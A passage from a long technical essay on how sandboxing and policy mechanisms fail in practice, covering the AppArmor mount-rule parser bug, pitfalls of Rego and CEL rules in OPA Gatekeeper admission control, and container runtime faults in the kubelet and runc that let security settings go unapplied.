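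In 2019 the Debian developer intrigeri assessed the effect on Debian in the thread Johansen had opened. The stable release's kernel did not support mount rules either, and only two packages in the next release seemed to use them. One was LXC, which Debian had never before confined with AppArmor by default, so a loose profile was no worse than before. The other was the virtualisation service libvirtd, whose profile was not meant as a strong boundary. intrigeri called the issue "unimportant for now" and cited Johansen's three-year delay as a further reason. That reason is weak, because Johansen had attributed the delay to other work.

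The official severity scores differed as sharply as they did for libseccomp. GCVE's record includes a score of 3.9 from Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu, and 9.8 from the US National Vulnerability Database. The database assumed a network attacker with no privileges, while Canonical assumed a local attacker with high privileges. Canonical's assumption fits the fault much better, since the attacker must already control a confined program that is allowed to mount filesystems.

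Debian's assessment was reasonable in 2019 because few programs used mount rules, but that could change without anyone changing the parser. The need for mount rules grew as systemd increasingly gave each service its own view of the file system, with some directories read-only or hidden. Inside a container, systemd needed AppArmor's permission to set this up.

LXC's developers found it hard to allow read-only remounts with any combination of the flags nosuid, nodev and noexec, because this required eight separate rules. One participant in Debian's *LXC AppArmor confinement breaks systemd v240* (2019) pointed out that some services also requested strictatime, which would double the number of rules, and asked for a way to mark flags as optional. Earlier, a comment in LXC's *apparmor*, a change to the code that generates profiles, had explained that the precise rule did not seem to work, so the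 profile would "allow all mounts until that is straightened out".

Rules that were too strict could also weaken protection inside the container by blocking other mechanisms from applying restrictions. Simon Déziel reported in the Launchpad thread that AppArmor had denied a read-only remount by systemd's network service because the remount's flags did not match the profile. The service kept running with the whole file tree writable, although its configuration specified strict protection. Déziel was unsure whether this was the same bug.

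The parser bug became urgent when LXC's developers merged a change to make newer versions of systemd work in privileged containers, where the container's root user is also root on the host. Aleksandr Mikhalitsyn, who had helped finish the parser fix, warned that the old parser would cause "a real security issue" with LXC 5.0.4. AppArmor's developers had already released the fix, but Ubuntu 22.04 still had the old parser.

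### When profiles depend on the wrong translation

A correct parser would enforce existing profiles more strictly than before. People had written and tested those profiles with the loose parser, so a profile could lack a rule that its program needed without anyone noticing. Ubuntu warned that the update might block mounts that used to work, especially in container managers. It advised checking the logs for new denials and adding explicit rules where needed, such as one that permits mounting proc at a particular directory. Such rules make an accidental permission deliberate, but people would add them only after something had broken.

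Some AppArmor profiles put the mount point where the source belongs, as in `mount options=(slave) /**,` instead of `mount options=(slave) -> /**,`. The old parser compiled this form, and the repaired one rejected it. Upstream version 3.1.5 accepted it again, but the change also affected rules that name both a source and a mount point. Johansen (2023), in *parser*, explains that for a rule such as `mount /snap/bin/** -> /**,` the parser now generated an extra permission that ignored the source.

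When a widened rule allows mounts, it allows too many. But snapd, which manages Ubuntu's snap packages, had a profile that used such a rule to deny mounts, and in AppArmor a denial overrides any permission. A rule about /snap/bin therefore blocked almost every mount. In *Merge fix mount regression in 2.13*, Johansen quotes the denial of a bind mount from /etc/ to /tmp/.snap/etc/, which another rule in the profile explicitly allowed. The Chromium browser's snap also failed to set up. AppArmor 3.1.6 fixed this by adding the missing condition in two places.

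The merge message in AppArmor (2023) calls the repair a "partial fix" that left a separate problem with denials in a later stage of the compiler. But the notes for AppArmor's *release 3.1.4* simply state that the release fixes the CVE.

The repair gave profile authors something LXC's developers had asked for. A rule can now combine `options=(ro,remount,bind)` with `options in (nosuid,nodev,noexec)` to require the first three flags and permit any of the others. An older AppArmor manual page had described this kind of combination as two alternatives, meaning that a mount with only the optional flags would also match. Profile authors who relied on that description would get a stricter rule than they expected from the repaired parser.

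AppArmor's developers sometimes choose to keep a rule loose. Some programs change a mount's options and set a flag such as make-slave in the same call. The kernel ignores that flag, so blocking the call would break the program without preventing anything. According to a comment in Debian's *mount.h*, AppArmor allows this combination by design.

### The Ubuntu release and the remaining systems

Ubuntu made the update available for testing in April 2024 and tried it with its own packages of snapd, LXC, libvirt and Docker. In September it released the update in stages, first through the ordinary updates channel, and kept the old version in the security channel so that users could easily go back. Machines that installed only security updates so kept the faulty parser for longer, as one administrator discovered. Ubuntu's notice, *USN-7035-1* (2024), came out more than eight years after Johansen's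 report.

Some distributions have left the flaw unfixed. In December 2025, Debian's *CVE-2016-1585* still listed Debian 11 and 12 as vulnerable and described the security impact as negligible. Debian 13 and later have the fix. Before the September 2024 update, Ubuntu's *CVE-2016-1585* (2019) also listed 18.04 as needing a fix, and 14.04 and 16.04 as awaiting assessment.

A current parser does not by itself ensure that mount rules are enforced as written, because Linux has since added a newer set of mount calls. In a kernel patch that restored one of the missing checks, Johansen noted that there was still a broader gap in AppArmor's control of these calls.

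### Tests of what a rule means

AppArmor had a large collection of test profiles, but according to its README, the simple tests check only whether the parser accepts legal profiles and rejects illegal ones. The make-slave rule was legal, so such a test would have passed even though the parser widened the rule. Some tests also depended on the old behaviour. After the repair, the parser rejected contradictory flags, and four profiles that the suite expected to compile failed. Mikhalitsyn noted that the new result was correct, and the developers changed the expected results.

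The later fixes added tests that check more than syntax. One test compiles two profiles that differ only in a denial for a directory that the permitted mount does not involve. The denial should have no effect, so the test checks that the resulting automata are identical. According to a comment in the test, it can fail even when the automata are equivalent, because the parser may number their states differently. A test that checked for a difference would have exposed the original fault. Adding `mount options=rw,` to the make-slave profile should change which mounts it allows, but under the old parser it changed nothing.

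Another kind of test loads a profile into the kernel and attempts a real mount. The developers didn't add one for Johansen's original example until April 2024. The existing test program could mount only ext2 file systems, so they first had to let it mount other types. The new test loads the make-slave rule as the only mount rule, tries to mount proc, and passes if the kernel refuses. According to AppArmor, the test and the version number were the only changes between the 4.0.0 tag and version 4.0.1.

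## OPA and Rego: rules evaluated on a description of a workload

Seccomp filters and AppArmor profiles act on a program while it runs, but OPA usually acts earlier. Many organisations use it with Kubernetes, a system that runs containers across a group of machines called a cluster, to decide whether a workload may start. OPA bases this decision on a JSON description of the workload and does not monitor the running process.

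### Admission control

A user asks Kubernetes to run a workload by sending an object to the cluster's API server. The object may be a pod, which is one or more containers that run together, or a larger object from which Kubernetes creates pods. Before the API server stores the object, the request goes through admission control, where built-in checks and outside services called webhooks can reject it.

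Gatekeeper is a webhook built on OPA. An administrator first installs a constraint template, which contains the logic of a rule, usually in Rego. The administrator then writes constraints, which supply the template's parameters and select the objects it covers. For example, Kubernetes (2019) used one template for two constraints, one requiring the label "hr" on every namespace and the other requiring "finance". (A Kubernetes namespace is a named division of a cluster and has nothing to do with the kernel namespaces that isolate containers.)

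Gatekeeper also audits objects already in the cluster. According to Open Policy Agent's *Runtime Flags*, it does this every 60 seconds by default and lists up to 20 violations per constraint, so a list of exactly 20 may be incomplete. The audit reports violations but does not stop the workloads.

In the first section's terms, the observation *o(a)* is the JSON object, which limits what any rule can check. Suppose two pods have descriptions that differ only in their image names, and neither description mentions a user. One image starts its program as an ordinary user and the other as root. This difference is recorded in the images but not in the JSON. A rule can't reliably infer it from the image name, because the owner of a registry can usually put a new image under an old name.

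Administrators usually deal with this by requiring the pod's description to include `runAsNonRoot: true`, a setting that instructs the machine running the pod not to start a container as root. The admission rule then only has to check for the setting, and that machine has to enforce it. After admission, OPA receives no more information about the pod unless someone submits another request or the audit examines the pod's description again. OPA can evaluate live events if a caller submits them, as the agent sandbox OpenShell does with network connections, but a Kubernetes admission webhook receives only requests to the API server.

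### Undefined values, "not" and "some"

A Rego rule gives a name a value if all the expressions in its body hold. Otherwise the rule is undefined, which means it has no value, not even false. Open Policy Agent's *Policy Language* illustrates this with a rule `v` that holds if "hello" equals "world", and a rule `w` that holds if `v != true`. Since `v` is undefined, comparing it with `true` is also undefined, so `w` is undefined even though `v` is not true.

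A reference to a missing field is also undefined. Comparing two existing values can produce false instead, but the difference rarely matters in practice, because either result stops a rule body from holding and `not` succeeds on both. In one of the documentation's examples, a policy lets the user bob make only read requests. For bob's DELETE request, `allow` is undefined rather than false, and `not allow` is still true.

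Variables cause a different kind of mistake. A rule body holds if some choice of values for its variables makes every expression true. In a cautionary example from OPA's documentation, the rule `no_bitcoin_miners` searches a list of applications for one whose name is not "bitcoin-miner". Its author means that no application is a miner, but the rule holds if at least one application is something else. To state the intended rule, an author can use the keyword `every`, or define a rule that finds a miner and then negate it.

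Whether an undefined result is too strict or too permissive depends on whether the rule allows or denies requests. If an `allow` rule refers to a missing field, `allow` is undefined, and a caller that requires `allow` to be true will block the request. If a `deny` rule refers to the same missing field, it produces no denial and the request goes through. Gatekeeper works the second way, because its templates define violations and it admits any object that has none.

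A wrong field name can therefore switch off a restriction without any error message. *Gatekeeper*, a training exercise from iximiuz Labs, demonstrates this fault. The cluster has a template and a constraint against images tagged "latest", and the action is set to deny, yet the cluster accepts `nginx:latest`. The rule refers to a field that pods do not have, so it never finds a violation. An administrator who checked only that the template and the constraint were installed would miss the fault.

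Even a rule's error message can stop the rule from denying a request. OPA's documentation shows a rule that should reject users in unapproved locations and uses `sprintf` to insert the user's name into its message. If the request has no name, the message is undefined, and because the message is part of the rule, the rule produces no denial, even though the name has no bearing on whether the location is approved. OPA now recommends a newer way of building messages, which prints `<undefined>` in place of the missing value and keeps the denial.

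### Three versions of one rule

Suppose the specification requires every container to run as non-root, and someone submits a pod with two containers. The container `web` has `runAsNonRoot: true` in its security settings, while `logger` has no security settings. For now, assume each container must have the setting itself. In the code below, `pod` is the submitted object. The code uses `allow` and `deny` for brevity, but a real Gatekeeper template would define violations with messages.

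The first version looks like a direct translation of the sentence:

```
allow if {
    some c in pod.spec.containers
    c.securityContext.runAsNonRoot == true
}
```

This rule admits the pod because it uses "some" where the specification has "every". When OPA tries `web` as the value of `c`, both expressions hold, so `allow` is true regardless of `logger`.

A second author reasons that one bad container is enough to reject a pod, so "some" belongs in a denial:

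```
deny if {
    some c in pod.spec.containers
    c.securityContext.runAsNonRoot == false
}
```

The quantifier is now right, but this version also admits the pod. The comparison is false for `web` and undefined for `logger`, which lacks the field. No container satisfies the body, so `deny` has no value. Writing `!= true` instead of `== false` would not help, because that comparison is also undefined when the field is missing.

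The third version puts `not` in front of the whole comparison:

```
deny if {
    some c in pod.spec.containers
    not c.securityContext.runAsNonRoot == true
}
```

For `logger`, the comparison is undefined, so `not` succeeds and the rule rejects the pod. In Rego, `not x == true` and `x != true` agree whenever `x` exists but differ when it is missing, even though they look equivalent to a programmer used to other languages.

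| Setting in `logger` (`web` always has `true`) | First version | Second version | Third version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Admits | Admits | Rejects |
| `false` | Admits | Rejects | Rejects |
| `true` | Admits | Admits | Admits |

The second version would pass a test that uses an explicit `false`. People testing for a forbidden value tend to set it explicitly, but in real pods the setting is more likely to be missing, because whoever wrote the pod never thought about it.

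The author could also have used `every` to keep the form of the original sentence, allowing the pod if every container has the setting. That rule gives the same three results as the third version. An `every` statement holds for an empty list, which is harmless here because a pod must have at least one container. But if the list is missing, the statement is undefined, so an `allow` rule that applied `every` directly to an optional list would block all pods without that list.

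### Containers outside the list

The third version checks only `spec.containers`, but a pod can have containers in two other lists. Init containers, in `spec.initContainers`, start before the main ones, often to prepare files or settings. Ephemeral containers, in `spec.ephemeralContainers`, are temporary ones that an administrator adds to a running pod for debugging. If both main containers comply but an init container runs as root, the third version admits the pod, although the specification forbids it.

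There is also an error in the other direction. Kubernetes lets an author put `runAsNonRoot` at the level of the pod, where it applies to every container that doesn't have its own setting. The third version rejects such a pod even though all its containers will run as non-root. The following version deals with both problems:

```
containers contains c if some c in pod.spec.containers
containers contains c if some c in pod.spec.initContainers
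containers contains c if some c in pod.spec.ephemeralContainers

pod_default := object.get(pod.spec, ["securityContext", "runAsNonRoot"], false)

deny if {
    some c in containers
    object.get(c, ["securityContext", "runAsNonRoot"], pod_default) != true
}
```

The first three lines collect all the containers in one set. Rego combines these rules by union, and a missing list adds nothing, so undefined values are convenient here. The function `object.get` returns a field's value, or a stated default if the field is missing. A container's own setting therefore takes precedence over the pod's, and a pod with neither counts as non-compliant. The comparison can safely use `!=` because both sides always have a value.

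The expression `not c.securityContext.runAsNonRoot` succeeds both when the container's setting is missing and when it is an explicit `false`. A rule that fell back on the pod's setting whenever this expression held would therefore admit a container that overrides the pod's setting to run as root.

Even correct Rego can miss ephemeral containers. They are added after the pod has started, through an update to a separate part of the pod called a subresource, so OPA can check them only if the API server sends those updates to the webhook. The set of subresources grows as Kubernetes gains features. Open Policy Agent's *Releases* records that Gatekeeper 3.20 added one, `pods/resize`, to its webhooks. Since version 3.21, a template can also be limited to certain operations, such as creation, update or deletion. If an administrator limited the non-root template to creation, it would again miss ephemeral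 containers, even with the same Rego code.

### A registry name without its slash

Gatekeeper has a public library of templates, so most administrators don't have to write Rego. They still have to supply parameters, and a template can apply a parameter differently from how the administrator intended. Yakir Kadkoda and Assaf Morag describe one such case in Aqua Security's *OPA Gatekeeper Bypass Reveals Risks in Kubernetes Policy Engines*.

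The template `k8sallowedrepos` restricts where container images may come from. An administrator lists permitted sources, and the rule accepts any image whose name begins with a string on the list. Suppose the administrator lists `myregistry.com`, intending to allow images from the registry at that host. The owner of a domain can put anything in front of it to form a host name, so the owner of example.net can create the host `myregistry.com.example.net`, and the rule will accept its images too.

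The same thing happens with accounts on Docker Hub, Docker's default public registry. An entry for `openpolicyagent` also covers any account whose name starts with `openpolicyagent-`, and anyone may register one.

Adding a slash to the end of each prefix fixes both cases. A slash cannot appear in a host name or an account name, so `myregistry.com/` matches only if the host name ends there. The rule still compares prefixes, but it now matches exactly the images the administrator intended.

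Aqua found many public examples of constraints without the slash, though its article gives no count. Google offers the template in its managed version of Gatekeeper. The researchers found a similar fault in a policy for Kyverno, another Kubernetes policy engine. The policy's code added an asterisk to the end of each approved name, which turned the name into a prefix pattern.

It is hard to call this a bug in the template, because Google Cloud's *Constraint template library* describes `K8sAllowedRepos` as requiring image names to begin with a string from the list, and it does. But an administrator who reads the parameter name `repos` will naturally enter the name of a repository or registry. The permissive reading is the default, and each user must add the character that prevents it.

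Aqua and Gatekeeper's security team responded with a second template, `k8sallowedreposv2`, in which an entry is an exact image name unless it contains a wildcard. An administrator who forgets something in the new template will probably get a rule that is too strict and notice when a legitimate image fails to start. The original template remains available, so existing constraints keep their old meaning until someone edits them. Aqua also extended its scanner Trivy to flag entries without the slash. The article's command for extracting the constraints from a running cluster requests the kind `K8sRequiredLabels`, so anyone who copies it will inspect the wrong constraints.

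Even with the slash, the rule compares only the text of image names. The short name `openpolicyagent/gatekeeper` and the full name `docker.io/openpolicyagent/gatekeeper` refer to the same Docker Hub image. Aqua recommends using the full form, `docker.io/openpolicyagent/`, in constraints. A constraint with only that entry rejects a pod that uses the short name, so cluster users have to write image names in the same form as the administrator.

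### A second engine for the same constraint

Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy* describes a feature, stable since version 1.30, that evaluates admission rules inside the API server instead of through a webhook. The rules use the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for writing conditions. The feature's proposal, Kubernetes' *KEP-3488*, argues that webhooks are less reliable because they depend on a separate service. If that service is down, the operator must either fail closed, which can stop people from using the cluster, or fail open, which lets unchecked objects in.

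Gatekeeper can use both engines. It uses a template to generate a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, which contains the logic, and each constraint to generate a binding, which puts the policy into effect. It has done this by default since version 3.20 for templates that contain suitable CEL code. *Gatekeeper*, a list of releases, dates that version to July 2025.

Gatekeeper does not translate Rego into CEL, so someone has to write the CEL by hand. A template can contain both. According to Open Policy Agent's *Enforcement points in Gatekeeper*, a constraint applies by default everywhere Gatekeeper can enforce it: the webhook, the audit, the gator command-line tool, which checks files before deployment, and the API server's built-in engine. The built-in engine accepts only CEL. Rules that depend on other objects in the cluster, or on outside data, have to stay in Rego and run in Gatekeeper.

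CEL and Rego can disagree when a field is missing. In CEL, reading a missing field is an error. A CEL version of the non-root rule that tests `runAsNonRoot` on every container without first checking that the field exists would fail with an error on `logger`, whereas the second Rego version reports no violation. The policy's `failurePolicy` setting determines only how the API server handles such errors. Under `Fail`, the default, it rejects the pod, which happens to be the right result. Under `Ignore`, it admits the pod. If the author includes the check, the condition is false for `logger`, and the pod fails validation under either setting.

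Mistakes with "some" and "all" can occur in CEL too. Open Policy Agent's *Integration with Kubernetes Validating Admission Policy*, written for Gatekeeper 3.16, when the feature was experimental, includes a CEL rule for required labels. An admission request can contain the new version of an object, the old version, or both. Creations have only the new version and deletions have only the old one, so the sample rule passes if either version has all the required labels. But updates have both, so if the old version has all the labels, the rule permits an update that removes one. A Rego rule that examined only the new version would reject the same update. The fix is to check only the old version for deletions and only the new version for creations and updates.

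The engines have also received different information. Platform One, a US military software programme that uses Gatekeeper, reproduces the release notes for Gatekeeper 3.22 in *chore(deps): update gatekeeper*. That release gave CEL rules running in Gatekeeper access to the namespace object, which holds facts such as the namespace's labels. The API server's engine already supplied this object. Before 3.22, the same CEL rule could therefore work in the API server but not in Gatekeeper's own webhook or audit if it depended on those labels.

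### Exemptions and scope

Most clusters exempt some namespaces from policy, such as those that contain Kubernetes' own components. Open Policy Agent's *Exempting Namespaces* describes several ways to do this, and they have different effects:

- A constraint can list excluded namespaces for itself.
- An object called Config can exclude namespaces from all constraints, separately for the webhook, the audit and other processes. Gatekeeper ignores this object unless its name is exactly `config`.
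- An administrator can start Gatekeeper with the option `--exempt-namespace` and then put an "ignore" label on the namespace. The API server no longer calls the webhook for objects there, but the audit still covers them.

The last method takes two steps because, if the label were enough, anyone who could edit a namespace could exempt everything in it. Gatekeeper accepts the label only on namespaces listed in its own configuration. That configuration can also use prefixes, and Config accepts patterns such as `kube-*`, so an administrator has to make sure that ordinary users cannot create a namespace with a matching name. This is the registry problem again, except that a hyphen does not mark the end of a namespace's name the way a slash marks the end of a host name.

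For some time, the policies that Gatekeeper generated for the API server did not follow all these exemptions. If an administrator exempted a namespace through Config, the webhook would admit a pod there but the generated policy would reject it. Both engines must allow a request, so the pod was rejected even though the exemption was set correctly. Version 3.21, released in November 2025, added the option `sync-vap-enforcement-scope`, which makes a generated policy follow the webhook's scope, the exclusions in Config and the exempt namespaces.

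The option was originally off by default. Version 3.22, from March 2026, turned it on, and the project plans to remove the option and always combine the scopes. According to OPA's release notes, the removal will change which objects are covered by the policies of administrators who have turned the option off. Platform One's *Update gatekeeper*, which reproduces the notes for version 3.23, reports that Gatekeeper now issues a deprecation warning for the option.

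Synchronising the exemptions is probably right, because an administrator who exempts a namespace expects the exemption to work everywhere. But it makes mistakes in exemptions more serious. If an administrator exempts a namespace too broadly, neither engine now checks its pods at admission, whereas before the change the API server's policy might still have caught one.

The policies Gatekeeper generated also did not support deletion requests until version 3.21, so a rule against deleting certain objects needed the webhook. Version 3.23 added documentation on how such rules work with the built-in engine.

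### Failures and delays

The choice of exemption method also matters when Gatekeeper is down. With the label, the API server doesn't call the webhook for that namespace, so an outage has no effect there. With Config, the API server still calls the webhook, and Gatekeeper applies the exemption. If the operator has set the webhook to fail closed, an outage blocks pods in the exempt namespace too.

By default, however, Gatekeeper's webhook fails open, so during an outage the cluster admits objects that the constraints forbid, and the next audit can only report them. A generated policy still works during an outage because it runs inside the API server, but it covers only constraints with CEL code. The cluster might therefore enforce its label rules but not its Rego rule about root.

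OPA's documentation also suggests the reverse arrangement, with the webhook as a backup in case the built-in engine fails open. Alibaba Cloud uses this arrangement in its Kubernetes service, where Gatekeeper converts CEL policies into the built-in form and the webhook checks again if the first check fails. This helps if the built-in policy is missing or cannot run. It offers less protection against a mistake in the CEL code, since the webhook may evaluate the same code. If the built-in policy is set to Fail, Kubernetes rejects the request on an error, whatever the webhook would have decided.

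Gatekeeper generates the policies and bindings from other objects, so they can also be out of date. By default, Gatekeeper waits 30 seconds before it generates a binding for a new kind of constraint, and until then the API server's engine does not enforce the constraint. In Open Policy Agent's *feat*, a reviewer of the original feature worked out how an administrator who switched generation on and off quickly could leave a binding without its policy. Gatekeeper updates templates and constraints in separate processes, and the slower one might miss the intermediate change. The reviewer accepted this for now because the generated policies failed open, so a leftover binding would do no harm, but wanted it fixed before users could choose to fail closed.

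Version 3.23 fixed a related fault. When an administrator removed the API server's engine from the list of places where a constraint applies, Gatekeeper left the old binding in the cluster, so the API server could keep enforcing the constraint. Version 3.21 had addressed the opposite case by making Gatekeeper immediately restore any policy or binding it generated if someone deletes it.

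## Container runtimes: security settings requested but not applied

Admission control can confirm that a pod's description contains a security setting, but several other programs must then pass the setting to the kernel. If one of them drops it, the container runs without the restriction, even though the description specified it correctly.

This differs from the faults in libseccomp and AppArmor's parser, where the kernel enforced a wrong rule. Here the rule is right but no program attaches it to the process, so the mechanism behaves as if *P* contained every observation. Reviewing or testing the policy file therefore won't reveal the fault. Users rarely notice it either, since a missing restriction doesn't block legitimate work. Tests in a running container detect a missing rule more easily than a wrong one, because any forbidden action succeeds unless another layer blocks it. A wrong rule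 may still give the right result most of the time, as libseccomp's did for eight of Horn's ten addresses.

### From the manifest to the kernel

Suppose a team has written a seccomp profile for its coding agent and wants Kubernetes to apply it. The setting goes through five steps:

1. In the pod's manifest, the file that describes it, the team sets `seccompProfile.type` to `Localhost` and `localhostProfile` to `profiles/agent.json`.
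2. The kubelet, the Kubernetes program that manages containers on each machine, turns this name into a path under /var/lib/kubelet/seccomp and passes it to a high-level container runtime, such as containerd or CRI-O.
3. The high-level runtime writes a file called `config.json`, which contains the profile's rules. If the team also wants an AppArmor profile, the file contains only that profile's name.
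4. A low-level runtime, such as runc, crun or youki, reads `config.json` and converts it into its own data structures.
5. The low-level runtime loads the seccomp filter into the kernel, selects the AppArmor profile and starts the program.

The Open Container Initiative (OCI), an industry group, defines the format of `config.json` and the behaviour of low-level runtimes. Its *OCI Runtime Spec v1.3* (2025) announced the version of the specification that runc 1.4 implements.

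Some settings become ambiguous or lose their effect in the first two steps. The value `RuntimeDefault` selects the runtime's own default profile, which Kubernetes warns can differ between runtimes and between releases of the same runtime. The same manifest can therefore result in different rules on two machines. A privileged container always runs without seccomp. According to Kubernetes' *KEP-135*, Docker began to enforce its default profile in version 1.10, when Kubernetes users had no way to choose another, so the Kubernetes developers disabled the profile to avoid breaking existing workloads. The next version of Kubernetes gave users some control.

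For the later steps, the Open Container Initiative (OCI) specification requires a runtime to apply every property in `config.json` outside the `process` section when it creates a container. If the runtime cannot apply a property as configured, it must generate an error and not create the container. The AppArmor profile is in the `process` section, so the runtime may wait to apply it until it starts the program, but it must then run the program as that section specifies.

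However, Open Container Initiative's *config.md* also requires runtimes to ignore properties they don't know, and runc's conversion code adds some interpretations of its own.

| What runc finds in `config.json` | What runc does |
|---|---|
| A field it does not know | Ignores the field |
| A seccomp flag it does not support | Returns an error |
| A capability (a kernel privilege) it cannot grant | Logs a warning and continues |
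| A seccomp section with no default action and no rules | Treats seccomp as disabled |
| A list of device permissions | Adds permissions of its own |

The warning about capabilities is harmless to security because a container without a requested privilege is just more restricted than intended. An unknown field is more dangerous because it might contain a restriction. If someone misspells `apparmorProfile`, the field is unknown and the container starts without the profile. A wrong field name in a Rego deny rule has much the same effect.

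The empty seccomp section could also have meant "block everything", since an allowlist with no entries would normally do that. Empty allowlists in the settings of coding agents such as Claude Code are ambiguous in the same way.

runc knowingly departs from its input when it sets device permissions. It appends its own permissions to the user's list, so users cannot turn them off. These include permission to create a device file for any device, though not to read or write every device. In a comment in the code, Sarai calls this behaviour "incorrect and arguably insecure" but is afraid to change it because nobody knows how many people depend on it. runc's developers removed one entry, for a virtual network device, in a preview of version 1.2, but restored it after the change broke some users' containers.

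### CVE-2023-2431: a profile with no name

In 2023 Tim Allclair found that the kubelet could lose a seccomp setting in the second step. According to Vellore Rajakumar (2023), in *[Security Advisory] CVE-2023-2431*, the affected pods "use localhost type for seccomp profile but specify an empty profile". These pods ran "unconfined", with seccomp disabled.

| Kubernetes series | Affected versions | First fixed version |
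|---|---|---|
| 1.27 | 1.27.0 to 1.27.1 | 1.27.2 |
| 1.26 | 1.26.0 to 1.26.4 | 1.26.5 |
| 1.25 | 1.25.0 to 1.25.9 | 1.25.10 |
| 1.24 and earlier | Up to 1.24.13 | 1.24.14 |

The manifest did not identify any rules, so the kubelet could not have enforced the ones the author intended. But by choosing `Localhost`, the author had asked for some restriction, and running the container with none was the only option certain to contradict that request. The kubelet could have applied the runtime's default profile or refused to start the container.

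*Return error for localhost seccomp type with no localhost profile defined* (Ingram, 2023) makes Kubernetes refuse to create a container if the manifest requests a localhost seccomp profile without naming one. This is consistent with how Kubernetes already handles a manifest that names a profile file that does not exist. The kubelet's old tests expected an empty result when the name was missing, so they passed despite the fault, and Ingram had to change them too.

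The field's description in the Kubernetes API may have contributed to the confusion. In an older version, reproduced in the documentation of the Rust library k8s_openapi, the profile name "must only be set" if the type is `Localhost`. This forbids a name with the other types but doesn't clearly require one with `Localhost`. A later version, reproduced on the Perl site MetaCPAN, requires a name for `Localhost` and forbids one for every other type.

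Vellore Rajakumar rated the issue low, at 3.4 out of 10, on the assumption that an attacker already had high privileges on the machine. That seems fair for many clusters, where anyone who can submit such a pod can also request `Unconfined` directly. It is less convincing where admission control bans `Unconfined`. A rule that accepts any pod whose profile type is `RuntimeDefault` or `Localhost` would have admitted a pod with an empty profile name, and that pod would have run unconfined despite the ban.

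### An AppArmor label that did not take effect

The kubelet's fault concerned an incomplete request. In runc, even a complete request for an AppArmor profile could fail to take effect.

runc selects an AppArmor profile by writing the profile's name to a file in /proc, where programs can change kernel settings. If runc writes to the wrong file, the write can succeed without the kernel receiving the name. In 2019 runc did not check that it was writing to the right file, so it could start a container without its AppArmor profile and report no error. This violated the OCI specification, which requires the runtime to run the program as `process` specifies.

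runc's developers responded with a check that the label was going to a genuine /proc file. The check was too coarse, because /proc contains many files that have nothing to do with labels, and they all pass it. Sarai (2025), in *runc container breakouts via procfs writes*, called the earlier fix "fairly limited" and announced CVE-2025-52881, a second fault with the same result. Red Hat's *CVE-2025-52881* identifies the first fault as CVE-2019-16884, whereas OSV's *GHSA-cgrx-mc8f-2prm* (2025) gives its number as CVE-2019-19921. Sarai's notice mentions both.

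If the label does not take effect, the container's process keeps runc's own label. On most systems with AppArmor, no profile then confines the process. The weakness also affected other settings that runc writes through /proc, including kernel parameters.

The maintainers already knew that their check was incomplete when Li Fubang and Tõnis Tiigi independently reported the fault. They had discussed the problem at conferences as future work and were preparing a more thorough solution. The fix was released on 5 November 2025 in runc 1.2.8, 1.3.3 and 1.4.0-rc.3. These versions open /proc files in a safer way that verifies the file itself, and do so for AppArmor labels, SELinux labels and kernel parameters. Versions 1.1 and earlier remain unfixed because the developers no longer support them.

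They also audited runc's other write operations and found no other problematic ones, though Sarai considers such mistakes easy to make and was still looking into ways to detect them automatically. Sarai also warned the developers of crun and youki, who found similar flaws in their runtimes. According to OSV, LXC probably avoids the label fault because it uses the host's copy of /proc instead of the container's. runc uses the container's copy to protect against a different kind of attack.

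The new checks were too strict at first. They rely on openat2, which may return a temporary error if another process renames or mounts something during a path lookup. runc tried each lookup up to 32 times, then refused to start the container and reported a possible attack. Some companies that tested the patches before publication saw these failures on busy machines that were not under attack. In a stress test on a laptop, Sarai measured a failure rate of about 3%. The released versions retry for longer, and Sarai could not reproduce the error in more than 50,000 runs.

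### Masked paths

Some files in /proc reveal information about the whole machine. For example, /proc/kcore gives access to the kernel's memory. `config.json` can list "masked paths" that the container must not be able to read. runc masks a file by mounting /dev/null, a special file that is always empty, on top of it.

Sarai announced CVE-2025-31133 in the same notice. OSV's *CVE-2025-31133* attributes it to insufficient verification that the object runc used to cover masked paths was really /dev/null. As with the labels, runc carried out an operation without checking that it had the intended effect. Masked paths are outside the `process` section, so the OCI specification required runc either to apply them when it created the container or not to create the container.

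A mask could also fail because its cover was missing. runc deliberately ignored "file not found" errors while masking, because a configuration may list files that don't exist on a particular machine and so don't need hiding. GitLab explains that the developers hadn't considered that the cover could be missing too. A missing cover produced the same error, and runc continued without hiding the file. The clone3 problem also came from one error code standing for two situations that called for different responses, but it had the opposite effect, because a filter's EPERM stopped programs that could have safely continued.

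runc's repaired versions fix both problems. Before that, Docker's and Podman's default AppArmor profile offered some protection, since it blocks unexpected writes to masked files even if the mask is missing. Sarai pointed out that this was no help in combination with CVE-2025-52881, because the AppArmor profile might be missing as well. The two layers look independent in `config.json`, and the kernel enforces them separately, but both depend on runc to put them in place. An administrator who counts them as two separate defences is assuming that runc attaches both correctly.

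### Landlock and the fields that old runtimes ignore

runc's developers could repair these faults because runc was not doing what the OCI specification required. A proposal to add Landlock to the specification raised a harder problem, in which a runtime drops a restriction because it follows the rules.

In January 2024, *Carry #1111* (Zheaoli, 2024) continued an earlier proposal to add a `landlock` section to `config.json`, which would list the file and network access that a container may have. Because older kernels support fewer Landlock restrictions, the draft also offered two modes. In best-effort mode, which the agent sandbox OpenShell also offers, the runtime enforces whatever the kernel supports and logs a warning about the rest. In strict mode, the runtime must return an error if the kernel cannot enforce a rule.

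A GitHub reviewer, rata, objected that strict mode would not be strict with an older runtime. Suppose an administrator selects it, and one machine in the cluster still has runc 1.2. That version does not support the `landlock` section, and the OCI specification requires runtimes to ignore unknown fields. It skips the whole section, including the instruction to fail if it can't enforce the rules, so the container starts normally with no Landlock restrictions. Landlock's maintainer, l0kod on GitHub, agreed that the design must not give users "a false sense of security".

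The draft also gave the setting a misleading name, `enableBestEffort`. According to the accompanying text, `true` disabled best-effort mode and `false` enabled it. An administrator who set it to `false` to get strict enforcement would have got best-effort mode instead, even on a runtime that supported Landlock.

#### An earlier case

The OCI's developers had run into the problem of unknown fields before. Linux records the owner of a file as a number, and a mount can translate these numbers so that a container sees different owners than the host does. When the developers added fields for this translation to `config.json`, older runtimes ignored them and set up the mounts incorrectly.

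In *config*, Sarai proposed adding an `idmap` mount option alongside the new fields. runc passes options it doesn't recognise to the file system, which normally rejects them, so an older version should stop with an error. This worked for ordinary mounts but failed for bind mounts, because the kernel ignores such options there and neither runc nor crun checked for them. The OCI specification still recommends the option to "ensure that older runtimes will not silently ignore this field".

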